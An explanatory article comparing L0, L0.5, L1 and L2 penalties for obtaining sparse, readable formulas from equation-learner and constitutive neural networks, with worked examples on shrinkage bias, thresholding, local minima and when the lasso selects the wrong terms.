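# Choosing among L0, L0.5, L1 and L2 penalties to get interpretable models from neural networks

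## Networks that can be read as formulas, and the penalties that shorten them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network's outputs are close to measured data. An ordinary network applies one simple non-linear function thousands or millions of times, and it is hard to tell from its trained weights why a given input produces a given output. Besides accurate outputs, researchers in physics and engineering often want an equation that they can read, check against theory and use outside the range of the data.

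One way to get such an equation is to build the network from familiar functions, such as a square, a sine or an exponential. The network multiplies each function by a trainable coefficient w and adds up the resulting terms, so its output can be written as a formula. The full formula is usually too long to be very useful, so researchers add to the training objective a penalty that grows with the coefficients. They hope training will then drive most coefficients to exactly zero, which removes their terms. A formula with few non-zero coefficients is called sparse.

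The L0 penalty counts the terms with nonzero coefficients. The L0.5 penalty adds up the square roots of the coefficients' absolute values, the L1 penalty adds up the absolute values themselves, and the L2 penalty adds up their squares. The same network trained on the same data can produce a different formula under each penalty.

### An equation learner

Martius and Lampert (2016), in *Extrapolation and learning equations*, introduced a layered network of this kind, the equation learner (EQL). Each hidden layer forms several weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum to its own function: the identity (which changes nothing), a sine, a cosine or an S-shaped curve. Other units multiply two sums. The last layer only computes weighted sums. One hidden layer is enough for a formula like 0.5·sin(2x₁) + 3x₁x₂, and a second allows nesting, such as the sine of a product. Kim, Lu and colleagues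 (2019), in *Integration of Neural Network-Based Symbolic Regression in Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery*, used the same design with units that square their input.

Martius and Lampert trained a network to predict how fast a pendulum's angle x₁ and angular velocity x₂ change. Divided by the gravitational acceleration, 9.81, the two target functions are x₂/9.81 and −sin(x₁). They used 1,000 slightly noisy samples, applied an L1 penalty to the weights for most of the run, and ignored every weight smaller than 0.01 when they read off the formulas. One trained network gave y₁ = 0.103·x₂ and y₂ = sin(−x₁). The true coefficient is 0.102, and sin(−x₁) equals −sin(x₁).

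The formula also stayed accurate outside the training range. On inputs up to twice as far from zero as any in the training data, the equation learner's typical error was 0.016, compared with 0.364 for an ordinary network, although both had fitted the training range well.

### An eight-term network for soft materials

An equation learner has weights inside its functions as well as in front of them, which makes a penalty's effect hard to follow. Constitutive neural networks are simpler, and much of the evidence on penalties comes from them. Their terms are candidate laws for how a material responds to stretching, squeezing or shearing.

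Strain measures how far a material has deformed from its resting shape, and stress is the force per unit area inside it. Stored energy is the energy that the deformation puts into each unit of volume, and its derivative with respect to the deformation gives the stress. A constitutive network outputs the stored energy, and training compares the derived stress with the measured stress. Deriving the stress from the energy guarantees that the resulting law respects thermodynamics.

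McCulloch, St. Pierre and colleagues (2023), in *On sparse regression, Lp-regularization and automated model discovery*, compared penalties on a network with eight terms. Its inputs, I₁ and I₂, summarise the deformation and do not change when the sample rotates. For an incompressible sample pulled to λ times its original length, I₁ = λ² + 2/λ and I₂ = 2λ + 1/λ². Both equal 3 at rest, so the terms use I₁ − 3 and I₂ − 3. Each term is the first or second power of one of these differences, either left as it is or put into an exponential.

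| Form of the term | From I₁ | From I₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | w₁(I₁ − 3) | w₅(I₂ − 3) |
| Exponential of the linear part | w₂[exp(a₂(I₁ − 3)) − 1] | w₆[exp(a₆(I₂ − 3)) − 1] |
| Square | w₃(I₁ − 3)² | w₇(I₂ − 3)² |
| Exponential of the square | w₄[exp(a₄(I₁ − 3)²) − 1] | w₈[exp(a₈(I₂ − 3)²) − 1] |

The numbers a₂, a₄, a₆ and a₈ are trainable too. Each of the eight terms is either in the formula or out of it, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible subsets, 28 with exactly two terms. Several subsets are textbook models, such as the neo-Hookean law (the first term alone) and the Mooney–Rivlin law for rubber (the first and fifth terms). The number of subsets doubles with every added term, so twenty terms allow more than a million. *CANN-EUCLID* (Alheit, Kumar and Peirlinck, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which the number of terms is the number of deformation measures times the number of inner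 functions times the number of outer functions.

*Automatic-Differentiation-Enabled Finite Element Model Updating* (2026) calls the energy from such a network directly interpretable because each output term corresponds to a single known building block. *Automated Constitutive Model Discovery by Pairing Sparse Regression Algorithms with Model Selection* (2025) is more reserved about the neural-network label and argues that these networks "structurally function as model libraries". That description fits the eight-term case well, since the network supplies candidate terms and the discovery comes mostly from the method that selects among them. Physical constraints alone are not enough to make that selection. *Sparse Constitutive Neural Networks for Hyperelasticity* (2026) points out that a network can satisfy all of them and still contain so many coupled contributions that nobody can tell which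 mechanism dominates.

### The objective and what can go wrong with it

Training with a penalty minimises a sum of two parts:

fitting error + α · (|w₁|^p + |w₂|^p + … + |w₈|^p)

The fitting error is the average squared difference between predicted and measured stress. The bracket is the Lp penalty, and α, which is never negative, is the penalty strength. When α = 0, training minimizes only the fitting error. A larger α puts more weight on keeping the coefficients small and less on accuracy. Setting p to 2, 1 or 0.5 gives the L2, L1 or L0.5 penalty. For p = 0, the bracket is the number of non-zero coefficients. Alheit and colleagues call an added Lp penalty the de facto route to a compact material law.

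Because the minimum of this sum is a compromise, the penalty can pull the surviving coefficients closer to zero than the values that the data alone would give. This systematic gap is the shrinkage bias. Martius and Lampert saw it as a "systematic underestimation" of the function values, and switched the penalty off for the last twentieth of training to remove it.

Selection bias affects which terms stay in the formula. Suppose one candidate term needs a coefficient of 10 and a slightly worse one needs only 0.1. L1 penalizes the better term a hundred times as much, so the worse one may be kept instead, even though the formula would be the same length with either. L0 penalizes both terms equally.

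The remaining difficulty is finding the minimum. A function is convex when its graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. A bowl has this shape, so a ball released anywhere inside it rolls to the bottom. On hilly ground, the ball stops in whichever valley it started in, though there may be a deeper one beyond the ridge. The bottom of each valley is a local minimum, a solution that no small change improves. Training follows the slope downhill much as the ball does, so it can also stop at a local minimum.

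Training can miss the true formula even when that formula is sparser than the one it finds. One of Martius and Lampert's test formulas was ⅓[(1 + x₂)·sin(πx₁) + x₂x₃x₄]. In nine runs out of ten, the equation learner settled in a local minimum, a less sparse approximation that used a cosine and was wrong outside the training range. When they removed the cosine units, the network found the right formula.

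Local minima can come from the fitting error or from the penalty. In the eight-term network, the numbers a₂ to a₈ appear inside exponentials, so the fitting error may have several local minima even without a penalty. McCulloch and colleagues therefore also studied a second network, whose eight terms are fixed powers (±2, ±4, ±6 and ±8) of the factors by which the material lengthens or shortens along its three main directions. Its stress is linear in the coefficients, so the fitting error is convex, and so is the sum of that error and an L1 or L2 penalty. A penalty with p below 1 is not convex and can create new local minima.

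### Where the penalties came from, and two confusing names

These penalties are much older than the networks. *Ridge Regression* (Hoerl and Kennard, 1970) introduced the first of them, which amounts to an L2 penalty, to handle correlated predictors rather than to shorten formulas. When predictors rise and fall together in the data, ordinary least squares tends to give coefficients that are far too large and depend heavily on the noise. Hoerl and Kennard proved that some positive penalty strength always brings the coefficients closer to the truth on average, because it adds a little bias but greatly reduces variance. They also considered dropping some of the correlated predictors, as later users of these penalties wanted to do, but found this unsatisfactory for anyone who wanted to use the equation to control a process.

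Frank and Friedman proposed the general version of the penalty, which allows any power from zero upwards, in 1993, and it became known as bridge regression. Tibshirani gave the L1 case its usual name, the lasso, in *Regression shrinkage and selection via the Lasso* (1996), and stressed that it sets some coefficients to exactly 0 and so gives interpretable models. McCulloch and colleagues note that geophysicists had used the same penalty on seismograms in the 1980s.

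The term "Lp norm" is strictly correct only when p is at least 1, though writers often use it for every p. A norm is a measure of length, and one of its defining rules is that the length of a sum never exceeds the sum of the lengths. When p is at least 1, the Lp penalty raised to the power 1/p obeys this rule, and for p = 2 it is ordinary distance. When p = 0.5, it breaks the rule. The coefficient pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have length 1, but their sum (1, 1) has length (√1 + √1)² = 4. The L0 count breaks a different rule, which is that doubling every coefficient must double the length, because doubling the coefficients leaves the count unchanged.

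McCulloch and colleagues use the label "L1/2" for the elastic net, which adds an L1 penalty to an L2 penalty, each with its own strength. The label can be mistaken for L0.5, which, unlike the elastic net, is not convex.

### Two terms that can stand in for each other

The eight-term network has an exact counterpart to the correlated predictors of 1970. In simple shear, where the top of a sample slides sideways relative to the bottom, I₁ and I₂ are equal. With only the first and fifth terms active, the shear stress is 2γ(w₁ + w₅), where γ is the amount of shear. Shear data alone can therefore determine only the sum of the two coefficients.

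Suppose the data require two non-negative coefficients to sum to 2. Every split of that sum fits equally well, so the choice between splits depends only on the penalty.

| w₁ and w₅ | L2 | L1 | L0.5 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.93 | 2 |
| 2 and 0 | 4 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |

Under L2, the even split has the smallest penalty, so both terms stay. Under L1, all the splits have the same penalty, and the outcome depends on where training started or on small chance variations in the data. Under L0.5 and L0, the penalty is smallest when everything is on one term and the other is deleted. The elastic net behaves like L2 here. With both strengths set to 1, its penalty is 4 for the even split and 6 for the single term. Anyone who reads "L1/2" as L0.5 when it means the elastic net will therefore expect the opposite result.

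The L0.5 column also shows how local minima arise. The choices (2, 0) and (0, 2) both have a penalty of 1.41, but between them the penalty rises to 2 at the even split. A training run that reaches one of them will stay there, even if the other fits further data slightly better. Under L0 the penalty is 2 everywhere between the two ends, so there is no slope to follow towards either.

Tension tests can distinguish the two terms, though only weakly at small deformations. The stress in tension is proportional to w₁ + w₅/λ. At a stretch of 10 per cent, a unit of w₅ contributes 91 per cent as much stress as a unit of w₁, and it contributes half as much only when the sample is stretched to twice its original length. Pairs of terms are often nearly interchangeable. When McCulloch and colleagues plotted the fitting error for every two-term model, some pairs in the eight-term network and most pairs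 in the network of fixed powers gave long, narrow valleys, along which one term can replace the other with little increase in error.

### One coefficient at a time

Ties show what a penalty does between terms. To see what it does to a single term, take the simplest material law, stress = w × strain. Least squares gives the best coefficient directly: the sum of strain times stress over all measurements, divided by the sum of squared strains. Call this unpenalised value z. The fitting error for any other w is then a constant plus c(w − z)², where c is the average squared strain. The constant has no effect on where the minimum lies, and a suitable unit for strain makes c equal to 1. With the penalty added, the problem is to find the w that minimises

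(w − z)² + α|w|^p

The same small problem describes each coefficient of a larger formula if the formula is linear in its coefficients and its terms are uncorrelated over the data and scaled in the same way. Terms in real constitutive networks are correlated, so the results hold only approximately, but they still explain most of the differences between the penalties. L2 divides z by a constant, L1 subtracts a constant from the size of z, and L0.5 and L0 leave a gap between zero and the smallest nonzero coefficient they allow. Every penalty except L2 has a removal threshold T, the size of z below which the term disappears.

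## Why the L2 penalty shrinks every term and removes none

With p = 2, the sum to minimise is (w − z)² + αw². Its slope is 2(w − z) + 2αw, and setting the slope to zero gives

w = z/(1 + α)

If a term's unpenalised coefficient is 3, an L2 penalty of strength α = 2 reduces it to 1. Reducing it to 0.01 takes α = 299, and no finite α reduces it to zero. The penalty divides every coefficient by the same number, 1 + α, so at α = 2 coefficients of 3 and 0.3 become 1 and 0.1. The larger coefficient shrinks by 2 and the smaller by only 0.2, and both terms remain in the formula.

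The L2 penalty removes no terms because its slope, 2αw, vanishes as w approaches zero, while the slope of the fitting error stays close to −2z, or −6 in this example. With α = 2, moving w from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.0002 to the penalty and takes about 0.06 off the fitting error, so the total falls. The same is true for any nonzero z, however small, if the move toward z is small enough.

*Adaptive Norm-Based Regularization for Neural Networks* (Qasim and Javed, 2026) gives an update in which each training step multiplies the weight by 1 − 2ηα, where η is the step size, and then adds the correction from the data. With α = 2 and η = 0.01, the multiplication removes 4 per cent of the remaining weight at each step. Without any correction from the data, 1.7 per cent of the starting value would still be left after 100 steps. Programmers call this penalty weight decay because of this gradual shrinking.

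A term can be absent after L2 training if the coefficient that best fits the data is exactly zero, or if it is negative and the network allows only non-negative coefficients. L2 also produces zeros when each coefficient is a product of separately penalised weights, but that is a different optimisation problem. Otherwise the terms stay. In the two eight-term networks of McCulloch and colleagues, L2 kept six terms in one and all eight in the other.

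### A disc has no corners

Adding a penalty is equivalent to minimising the fitting error while keeping the penalty within some limit. For two coefficients, the L2 limit w₁² + w₅² ≤ r² is a disc around the origin. Points with equal fitting error form ellipses around the unpenalised solution, which normally lies outside the disc. The penalised solution is the point where the smallest ellipse that reaches the disc touches its edge.

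The fifth term vanishes only if the two shapes touch on the w₁ axis. On a disc of radius 1, that point is (1, 0), where the rim is perpendicular to the axis. Moving along the rim until w₅ = 0.1 therefore lowers w₁ only from 1 to 0.995. Because a small w₅ reduces w₁ so little, the solution leaves the axis if the fifth term improves the fit at all. On an L1 diamond with a corner at (1, 0), the same change in w₅ would lower w₁ to 0.9.

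### Stable answers when terms overlap

Hoerl and Kennard introduced ridge regression for correlated predictors, where the L2 penalty works well. Suppose the measurements fix the sum of two coefficients at 2 but hardly constrain their difference, because an error in the difference adds only a thousandth as much to the fitting error as an equal error in the sum. A little noise can then greatly change the best-fitting difference. One set of measurements might give coefficients of 11 and −9, and a repeat of the experiment might give −9 and 11. With an L2 penalty of strength 0.2, the first set gives 1.01 and 0.81, and the second gives 0.81 and 1.01.

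The L2 penalty also makes the solution unique whenever the fitting error is convex. When two terms are interchangeable, many combinations of their coefficients fit equally well, but adding the squared coefficients to the error leaves only one combination with the lowest total.

This works well for prediction, because the wild swings are gone and the sum has shrunk only from 2 to 1.82. It works against anyone who wants a short formula, because the stability comes from spreading the coefficient over both terms, as in the even split that L2 produced in simple shear, and neither term ends up near zero.

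L2 can even bring back a term that the fit drops without a penalty. McCulloch and colleagues fitted the two-term Mooney–Rivlin law to tests on human brain tissue. Without a penalty, the best fit had w₁ = 0 and w₅ = 0.84, so only the second term remained. Under a strong penalty with powers from 1.5 to 8, including L2, w₁ rose to between 0.26 and 0.36 and w₅ fell to between 0.27 and 0.47, so the formula had both terms.

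### Deleting the small coefficients afterwards

After training a network with L2, anyone can still make it sparse by deleting the small weights. This is called magnitude pruning, and engineers routinely use it to shrink neural networks. Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning for Efficient Deterministic Global Optimization over Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, describe the usual procedure, which is to train the network until it converges, rank its weights by absolute value, delete the smallest, and retrain the rest from their current values. Each round deletes the same fraction of the remaining weights, so a rate of 20 per cent leaves 80, then 64, then 51 per cent. A penalty during training helps by making more weights small enough to delete without much damage. The paper's aim was a network that takes less computation to use inside an optimisation problem. Pruning does not turn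 the network into a formula, because the remaining weights still have no individual meaning.

Rudy, Brunton and colleagues (2016), in *Data-driven discovery of partial differential equations*, applied a cut-off to named terms. Their method, PDE-FIND, looks for an equation that links a quantity's change over time to its variation in space. It computes a library of candidate terms from the data, such as the quantity u, its spatial derivatives and their products, and looks for a few whose weighted sum matches the measured rate of change. The search alternates between two operations:

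1. Fit all remaining terms by ridge regression, that is, with an L2 penalty.
2. Delete every term whose coefficient is below a cut-off, and return to the first step with the survivors.

Rudy and colleagues decided against L1 because it "tends to perform poorly with highly correlated data". Their method found the right terms for all seven equations in their main test, including the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, but the coefficients were less reliable. With 1 per cent noise, the average coefficient error was 0.8 per cent for Burgers' equation, a simple model of a steepening wave, and 70 per cent for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which contains a fourth derivative.

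The same alternation can turn an ordinary neural network into a formula. In *Data-driven model discovery and model selection for noisy biological systems*, a network first learns the unknown part of a system's dynamics. Repeated ridge regression with a cut-off then replaces the network's output with a few terms from a library.

### The cut-off does the selecting

When terms are uncorrelated, the L2 penalty contributes little to the choice of which to keep. It shrinks each least-squares coefficient z to z/(1 + α), so a cut-off Δ keeps a term only if |z| is at least (1 + α)Δ. With α = 2 and Δ = 0.5, that threshold is 1.5, so plain least squares with a cut-off of 1.5 keeps the same terms.

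When terms are correlated, the penalty does affect which coefficients are small, but the cut-off can still matter far more. Dooley, Bartók and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Equation Discovery for Nonlinear Liquid Film Flows*, found their results fairly insensitive to the ridge strength compared with the cut-off. They simulated a thin film of liquid whose height h obeys a two-term equation,

hₜ = −h³hₓₓₓₓ − 3h²hₓhₓₓₓ

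where each subscript stands for one derivative in time or space. They then tried to recover it from a library of 60 terms. At the highest cut-offs nothing survived. Lower down came formulas of one or two terms, then a band of cut-offs that kept exactly the right two, and finally formulas that grew until they held all 60. The sweep produced 90 different formulas, only five of them with fewer than five terms.

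Choosing the cut-off therefore requires a rule, and the usual rules penalise each term. Rudy and colleagues pick the cut-off that minimises the squared error plus a constant times the number of non-zero coefficients. *Extracting Single-Mode Rayleigh–Taylor Instability dynamics from data via SINDy* (2026), which studies a heavy fluid sinking into a lighter one, also adds to the error a penalty on the number of terms. Both methods use L2 for the fitting and an L0 penalty for the final choice.

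### Small coefficients that matter

A cut-off treats terms with small coefficients as unimportant, but a term's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by its function. In the eight-term network, at a stretch of 10 per cent, I₁ − 3 is about 0.028 and its square is about 0.0008. The squared term needs a coefficient about 35 times as large to store the same energy, so a cut-off on the raw coefficients is more likely to keep it.

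The usual remedy is to rescale the candidate terms so that their values over the data have the same overall size. Dooley and colleagues do this before applying the cut-off. *Towards a data-scale independent regulariser for robust sparse identification of non-linear dynamics* (2026) argues that when the data are noisy, rescaling distorts the coefficients and makes a cut-off on their size unreliable. It proposes instead to judge each term by its coefficient of variation, which measures how much the estimated coefficient varies relative to its average.

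Some terms with small coefficients are essential. Burgers' equation contains a friction term, εuₓₓ, in which ε may be tiny, but the second derivative uₓₓ is enormous at a steep wave front, and without friction the front would become a vertical jump. *Balance-Guided Sparse Identification of Multiscale Nonlinear PDEs with Small-coefficient Terms* (2026) presents a method for such equations that ranks terms by their contribution to the equation's balance and stops removing them when a removal more than triples the remaining error.

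Correlated terms cause a different problem that rescaling cannot fix. Suppose four interchangeable terms together need a coefficient of 2. A weak L2 penalty gives each about 0.5. A cut-off of 0.6 then deletes all four and loses their whole effect, while an unrelated term with a coefficient of 0.7 survives. If only one of the four were deleted and the model refitted, the other three would rise to about 0.67, above the cut-off.

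Redundant terms can also look important. One of the better formulas that Dooley and colleagues found was

hₜ = −0.860h³hₓₓₓₓ − 3.76h²hₓhₓₓₓ + 1.23h³hₓhₓₓₓ

The last term does not belong in the formula. It differs from the term before it only by a factor of h, which is close to 1 in the calmer parts of the data, so the two terms there nearly equal a single term with a coefficient of −2.53. The correct two-term formula, fitted to the same data, has a coefficient of −2.44 for that term. These coefficients come from a final refit without the L2 penalty, which had kept both terms of such pairs in the formula. Ranking terms by coefficient size alone would place the redundant term (1.23) above a correct one (0.860).

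### L1 or L2 before a cut-off

If the cut-off removes the terms, the penalty only has to rank the coefficients so that the cut-off removes the right ones. Lastruccio and colleagues report "no clear consensus" in the pruning literature on whether L1 or L2 does this better, with some studies favouring L1 and others L2. Their own experiments do not answer the question, because they compare magnitude pruning with a third penalty designed to remove whole units.

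A theorem about linear models suggests one reason for the disagreement. Wang, Weng and Maleki (2017), in *Which Bridge Estimator Is the Best for Variable Selection?*, studied methods that first fit with an Lp penalty, for p of 1 or more, and then apply a cut-off to the coefficients. Among methods that find the same share of the true terms, the one that lets in the fewest false terms is the one whose coefficients were closest to the truth on average before the cut-off. That method uses L2 when noise is very large, even if most of the true coefficients are zero, and L1 when noise is low and there are enough measurements.

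The proof assumes random, independent inputs and a number of measurements that grows in proportion to the number of terms. Terms can still be correlated by chance, which is why L2 can change the order of the coefficients at all. Simulations with correlated inputs agreed with the main conclusions. Wang and colleagues associate low noise with engineering, where people control measurements carefully, so their result favours L1 before the cut-off for many material tests.

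Ridge regression can still seem to remove terms when people use it to look for equations, but some of the credit probably belongs to the cut-off applied with it. In *Learning Interactions in Reaction Diffusion Equations by Neural Networks*, L1 left redundant terms in the learned equation, probably because the data were correlated. The remedies were a cut-off on rescaled coefficients and the ridge procedure from PDE-FIND. Both include a cut-off, while the L1 fit had none. Wang and colleagues proved that adding a cut-off improves L1's selection too, over a wide range of settings.

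## How the L1 penalty removes terms and biases the rest

With p = 1, the sum to minimise is (w − z)² + α|w|. Take a positive z first. For any w above zero, the slope of the sum is 2(w − z) + α, which vanishes at w = z − α/2. This solution exists only if z is larger than α/2, because the slope formula holds only for positive w. If z is smaller, the sum rises on both sides of w = 0, and the minimum lies exactly at zero. A negative z gives the mirror image. The full rule is therefore:

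- If |z| is at most α/2, then w = 0.
- If |z| is larger than α/2, then w keeps the sign of z and has the size |z| − α/2.

Statisticians call this soft thresholding. Its removal threshold is T = α/2.

L1 can produce zeros because its slope is α at every positive w, however small, whereas the slope of L2 shrinks to zero as w approaches zero. Moving w away from zero at first reduces the fitting error at a rate of 2|z|, so the term enters the formula only if 2|z| exceeds α.

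Removing every term with an unpenalised coefficient of up to 1 takes α = 2. A coefficient of 3 then comes out as 2.

| Unpenalised coefficient z | Under L1, α = 2 | Under L2, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 30 | 29 | 10 |

### One number sets the threshold and the bias

L1 removes terms whose coefficients are smaller in magnitude than T and shrinks every surviving coefficient by exactly T. Raising T to remove larger unwanted terms therefore also shrinks the wanted ones more. Because the reduction is the same for all survivors, it matters most for terms that are real but small. At α = 2, a coefficient of 30 shrinks by 3 per cent and a coefficient of 1.2 by 83 per cent.

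McCulloch and colleagues found that L1 removed terms effectively only at large penalty strengths, often around 1, and that this frequently changed which terms survived as well as their coefficients. Penalty strengths from different papers are not directly comparable, though. *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties* (Zou, 2006) halves the squared error when deriving the soft-threshold rule, so the threshold equals the penalty strength instead of half of it.

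The link between threshold and bias also creates a trade-off between accurate predictions and a short formula. Suppose one true term has a coefficient of 3, and noise gives ten false terms unpenalised coefficients of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. A threshold of 1 removes all ten false terms but makes the true coefficient 1 too low, so the squared errors of the eleven coefficients sum to 1. A threshold of 0.68 reduces this sum to its minimum of 0.63, but keeps the four largest false terms. If the terms are uncorrelated and equally scaled, this threshold also predicts best. Choosing α by how well the formula predicts new data therefore tends to give too long a formula. Zou recounts that Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved a general version of this in 2004, showing that the penalty strength that is best for prediction keeps many noise terms.

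### Convexity and local minima

The function |w| is convex because its graph is V-shaped. If the model is linear in its coefficients, the L1-penalised loss is therefore also convex, so every local minimum is a global one.

A V-shaped function is convex but not strictly convex. Strict convexity requires the graph to run below the straight line everywhere between any two of its points, and a line between two points on the same arm of a V lies along the graph. A strictly convex function has at most one minimum, whereas a function that is only convex can have several. These are all equally low, and every point between them is also a minimum, so training cannot get stuck at a higher one.

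A function that is not strictly convex does not necessarily have separate local minima, though people often confuse the two properties. McCulloch and colleagues list "not strictly convex, local minima" among the disadvantages of L1 and make the same connection in some of their figure captions. But when they discuss the two-term Mooney–Rivlin law, they report two separate minima only for powers below 1.

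Ryan Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, worked out what a flat set of minima looks like for linear models. There is either one solution or infinitely many. All of them make the same predictions and have the same sum of absolute coefficients, and no term has a positive coefficient in one and a negative coefficient in another. They can still contain different terms. In an example with ten candidate terms and five measurements, two algorithms returned these coefficients for the first four terms, and zero for the other six:

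- −0.893, 0.620, 0.375 and 0.497
- −0.893, 0.869, 0.624 and 0

Both solutions are optimal, but one formula has four terms and the other has three. If someone had run only one of the algorithms, their conclusion about the fourth term would have depended on which one they ran.

Tibshirani also proved that such ties have probability zero if the values of the candidate terms come from a continuous distribution. This covers most observational data, but not terms that coincide by construction, as the first and fifth terms of the eight-term network do in simple shear. *On the Distribution, Model Selection Properties and Uniqueness of the Lasso Estimator* gives a two-coefficient example in which ties occur in about 32 per cent of data sets. According to that 2017 paper, changing the penalty strengths slightly would break the tie, but it would also amount to choosing between the models in advance.

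A convex penalty does not remove local minima that come from the fitting error. McCulloch and colleagues trained both their networks 100 times from different starting weights. Under a strong L1 penalty, the eight-term network with exponentials ended with a single term, but which term remained varied between runs. The network of fixed powers, whose fitting error is convex, ended with similar terms each time.

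L1 can also turn a saddle point of a non-convex loss into a local minimum where training can get stuck. In an equation learner, a signal is multiplied by one weight entering a unit and another leaving it, so a term's coefficient can be a product uv. Suppose the best fit is uv = 3, the fitting error is (uv − 3)², and the penalty is 0.2(|u| + |v|). Without the penalty, u = v = 0 is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the error falls in some directions, so training can leave it. With the penalty, raising both weights to 0.01 reduces the error by only 0.0006 but adds 0.004 to the penalty, so the origin is now a local minimum. The total loss there is 9, compared with about 0.7 when both weights are near 1.73.

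### Why training hovers around zero

Soft thresholding puts the minimum at exactly zero, but ordinary training rarely lands there. For example, when z = 0.5 and α = 2, the correct answer is w = 0. If training with a step size of 0.01 reaches w = 0.004, the slope is 1.008, so the next value is −0.006. The penalty's slope changes sign below zero, so the total slope becomes −3.012 and the next step overshoots to 0.024. The following values are 0.014, 0.003 and −0.007, and w keeps crossing zero without ever settling there.

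Kumar (2024), in *GD doesn't make the cut*, studied the simplest case, a penalty with no data. Each step moves the weight by the step size times α. Unless the starting value is an exact multiple of that distance, the weight jumps back and forth over zero forever. A stronger penalty makes the jumps longer, and Kumar showed that raising the penalty can increase the sum of absolute weights. Smaller steps shorten the jumps but do not produce exact zeros.

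Adam, the optimiser that McCulloch and colleagues used, divides each step by a running average of recent slope sizes, which changes the length of the jumps but does not stop them. In *spred*, Ziyin and Wang (2022) tested plain gradient descent and Adam on a linear problem with uncorrelated inputs, where the correct L1 solution is known. Even with the best of four step sizes from 1 down to 0.001, neither optimiser gave a sparse solution when trained directly on the L1 objective.

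A proximal step solves the problem by handling the penalty separately. Each update has two parts:

1. Take an ordinary gradient step on the fitting error alone, and call the result v.
2. Apply soft thresholding to v, with a threshold equal to the step size times α.

In the example above, the first part moves w from 0.004 to 0.014. The threshold is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, so the second part sets w to exactly zero. The next gradient step moves it to 0.01, which is still below the threshold, so it is set to zero again. If z is 3 instead, the weight settles at 2, as the soft-threshold rule requires. *Flexible, Non-parametric Modeling Using Regularized Neural Networks* (2020) and *Compressed Learning of Deep Neural Networks for OpenCL-Capable Embedded Systems* (2019) both recommend this update for neural networks because it gives exact zeros. *Stochastic Training of Neural Networks via Successive Convex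 Approximations* (2017) instead replaces the fitting error with a quadratic approximation at each iteration and solves the resulting L1 problem with a specialised method, so the weights are exactly sparse throughout training.

Networks with non-negative coefficients can get the same effect without a separate proximal step. For positive w the penalty is αw, so its contribution to a gradient step on the whole sum is to subtract the step size times α. If the program then resets any negative coefficient to zero, the result is identical to that of a proximal step.

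The alternative is to train as usual and delete whatever is close to zero at the end. The cut-off is easier to choose than after L2 training, since L1 has already pushed the unwanted weights close to zero. It must still be larger than the jumps. In the example, a cut-off of 0.001 would miss the weight at every value listed. But it should not be much larger, because a term whose unpenalised coefficient is only slightly above T survives with a tiny coefficient and could be deleted by mistake.

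### When L1 keeps the wrong terms

The soft-threshold rule treats each term on its own. When terms are correlated, shrinking one coefficient leaves part of the data unexplained, and another term may explain it. *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* (Zhao and Yu, 2006) showed that L1 can then keep a false term no matter how much data there is.

Their smallest example has three candidate terms. The first two, x₁ and x₂, are independent and have variance 1. The third is mostly a mixture of them,

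x₃ = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓e

where e is independent noise, also with variance 1. The measured quantity is 2x₁ + 3x₂ plus noise, so x₃ does not belong in the formula.

Suppose L1 left x₃ out. Because x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, the penalty shrinks each of their coefficients by α/2, leaving (α/2)(x₁ + x₂) unexplained, which is very similar to x₃. Giving x₃ a small positive coefficient then reduces the fitting error at a rate of 2 × (α/2) × (⅔ + ⅔) = 4α/3, while the penalty grows at a rate of only α, so x₃ enters the formula. Both rates are proportional to α, so no penalty strength keeps x₃ out without removing every other term too.

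If the true formula is −2x₁ + 3x₂, the unexplained part is (α/2)(−x₁ + x₂), so the two contributions of ⅔ now cancel and L1 leaves x₃ out. With unlimited data, L1 gives the following formulas.

| α | Truth is 2x₁ + 3x₂ | Truth is −2x₁ + 3x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2x₁ + 3x₂ | −2x₁ + 3x₂ |
| 1 | 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5x₃ | −1.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ |
| 2 | 0.8x₂ + 1.8x₃ | −x₁ + 2x₂ |
| 5 | 0.83x₃ | 0.5x₂ |

In the middle column, strengthening the penalty first increases the false term's coefficient, then removes both true terms before the false one. Zhao and Yu saw the same order in a simulation with 1,000 samples. As they relaxed the penalty from its maximum, the false term, x₃, entered first and stayed in the model.

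The general test is their irrepresentable condition. It fits each false term by least squares as a weighted sum of the true terms, reverses the sign of every weight whose true term has a negative coefficient, and adds up the weights. The total must lie between −1 and 1 for every false term. In the example it is 4/3 for the first truth and 0 for the second. For linear models with a fixed number of terms, Zhao and Yu proved that if the condition holds, the probability that L1 selects exactly the right terms approaches 1 as the data grow. If it fails, that probability does not approach 1 for any choice of penalty strength. Totals that approach 1 are a borderline case. Zou independently derived nearly the same necessary condition.

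The condition always holds if there is only one true term, or only two candidate terms in all, as long as no two terms are perfectly correlated. It also holds if every correlation is smaller than 1/(2q − 1), where q is the number of true terms. That limit is ⅓ for two true terms and 1/7 for four. The correlations of ⅔ in the example are well above it.

To see how often the condition holds elsewhere, Zhao and Yu tested it on random correlation matrices. With eight candidate terms, it held in every case when one term was true, in 73 per cent of cases when two were true and in 34 per cent when four were. With 32 candidates and eight true terms, it held in 22 per cent. They also generated 100 data designs with 32 candidates and five true terms, and checked whether L1 found the right formula at any penalty strength. It almost always did when the condition held comfortably, and almost never did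 when the condition failed by a wide margin.

Random matrices are only a rough guide to material tests, where the condition probably holds less often. The terms of a constitutive network all grow with the deformation, so they are strongly correlated. If the network allows only non-negative coefficients, there is also no cancellation between opposite signs, which is what kept x₃ out in the second case. Nobody can check the condition in advance for a new material, because it depends on which terms belong in the true model.

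### Refitting the survivors

The easiest way to remove shrinkage bias is to retrain the surviving terms without a penalty. A coefficient that L1 lowered from 3 to 2 then returns to 3, if its term is uncorrelated with the terms L1 removed.

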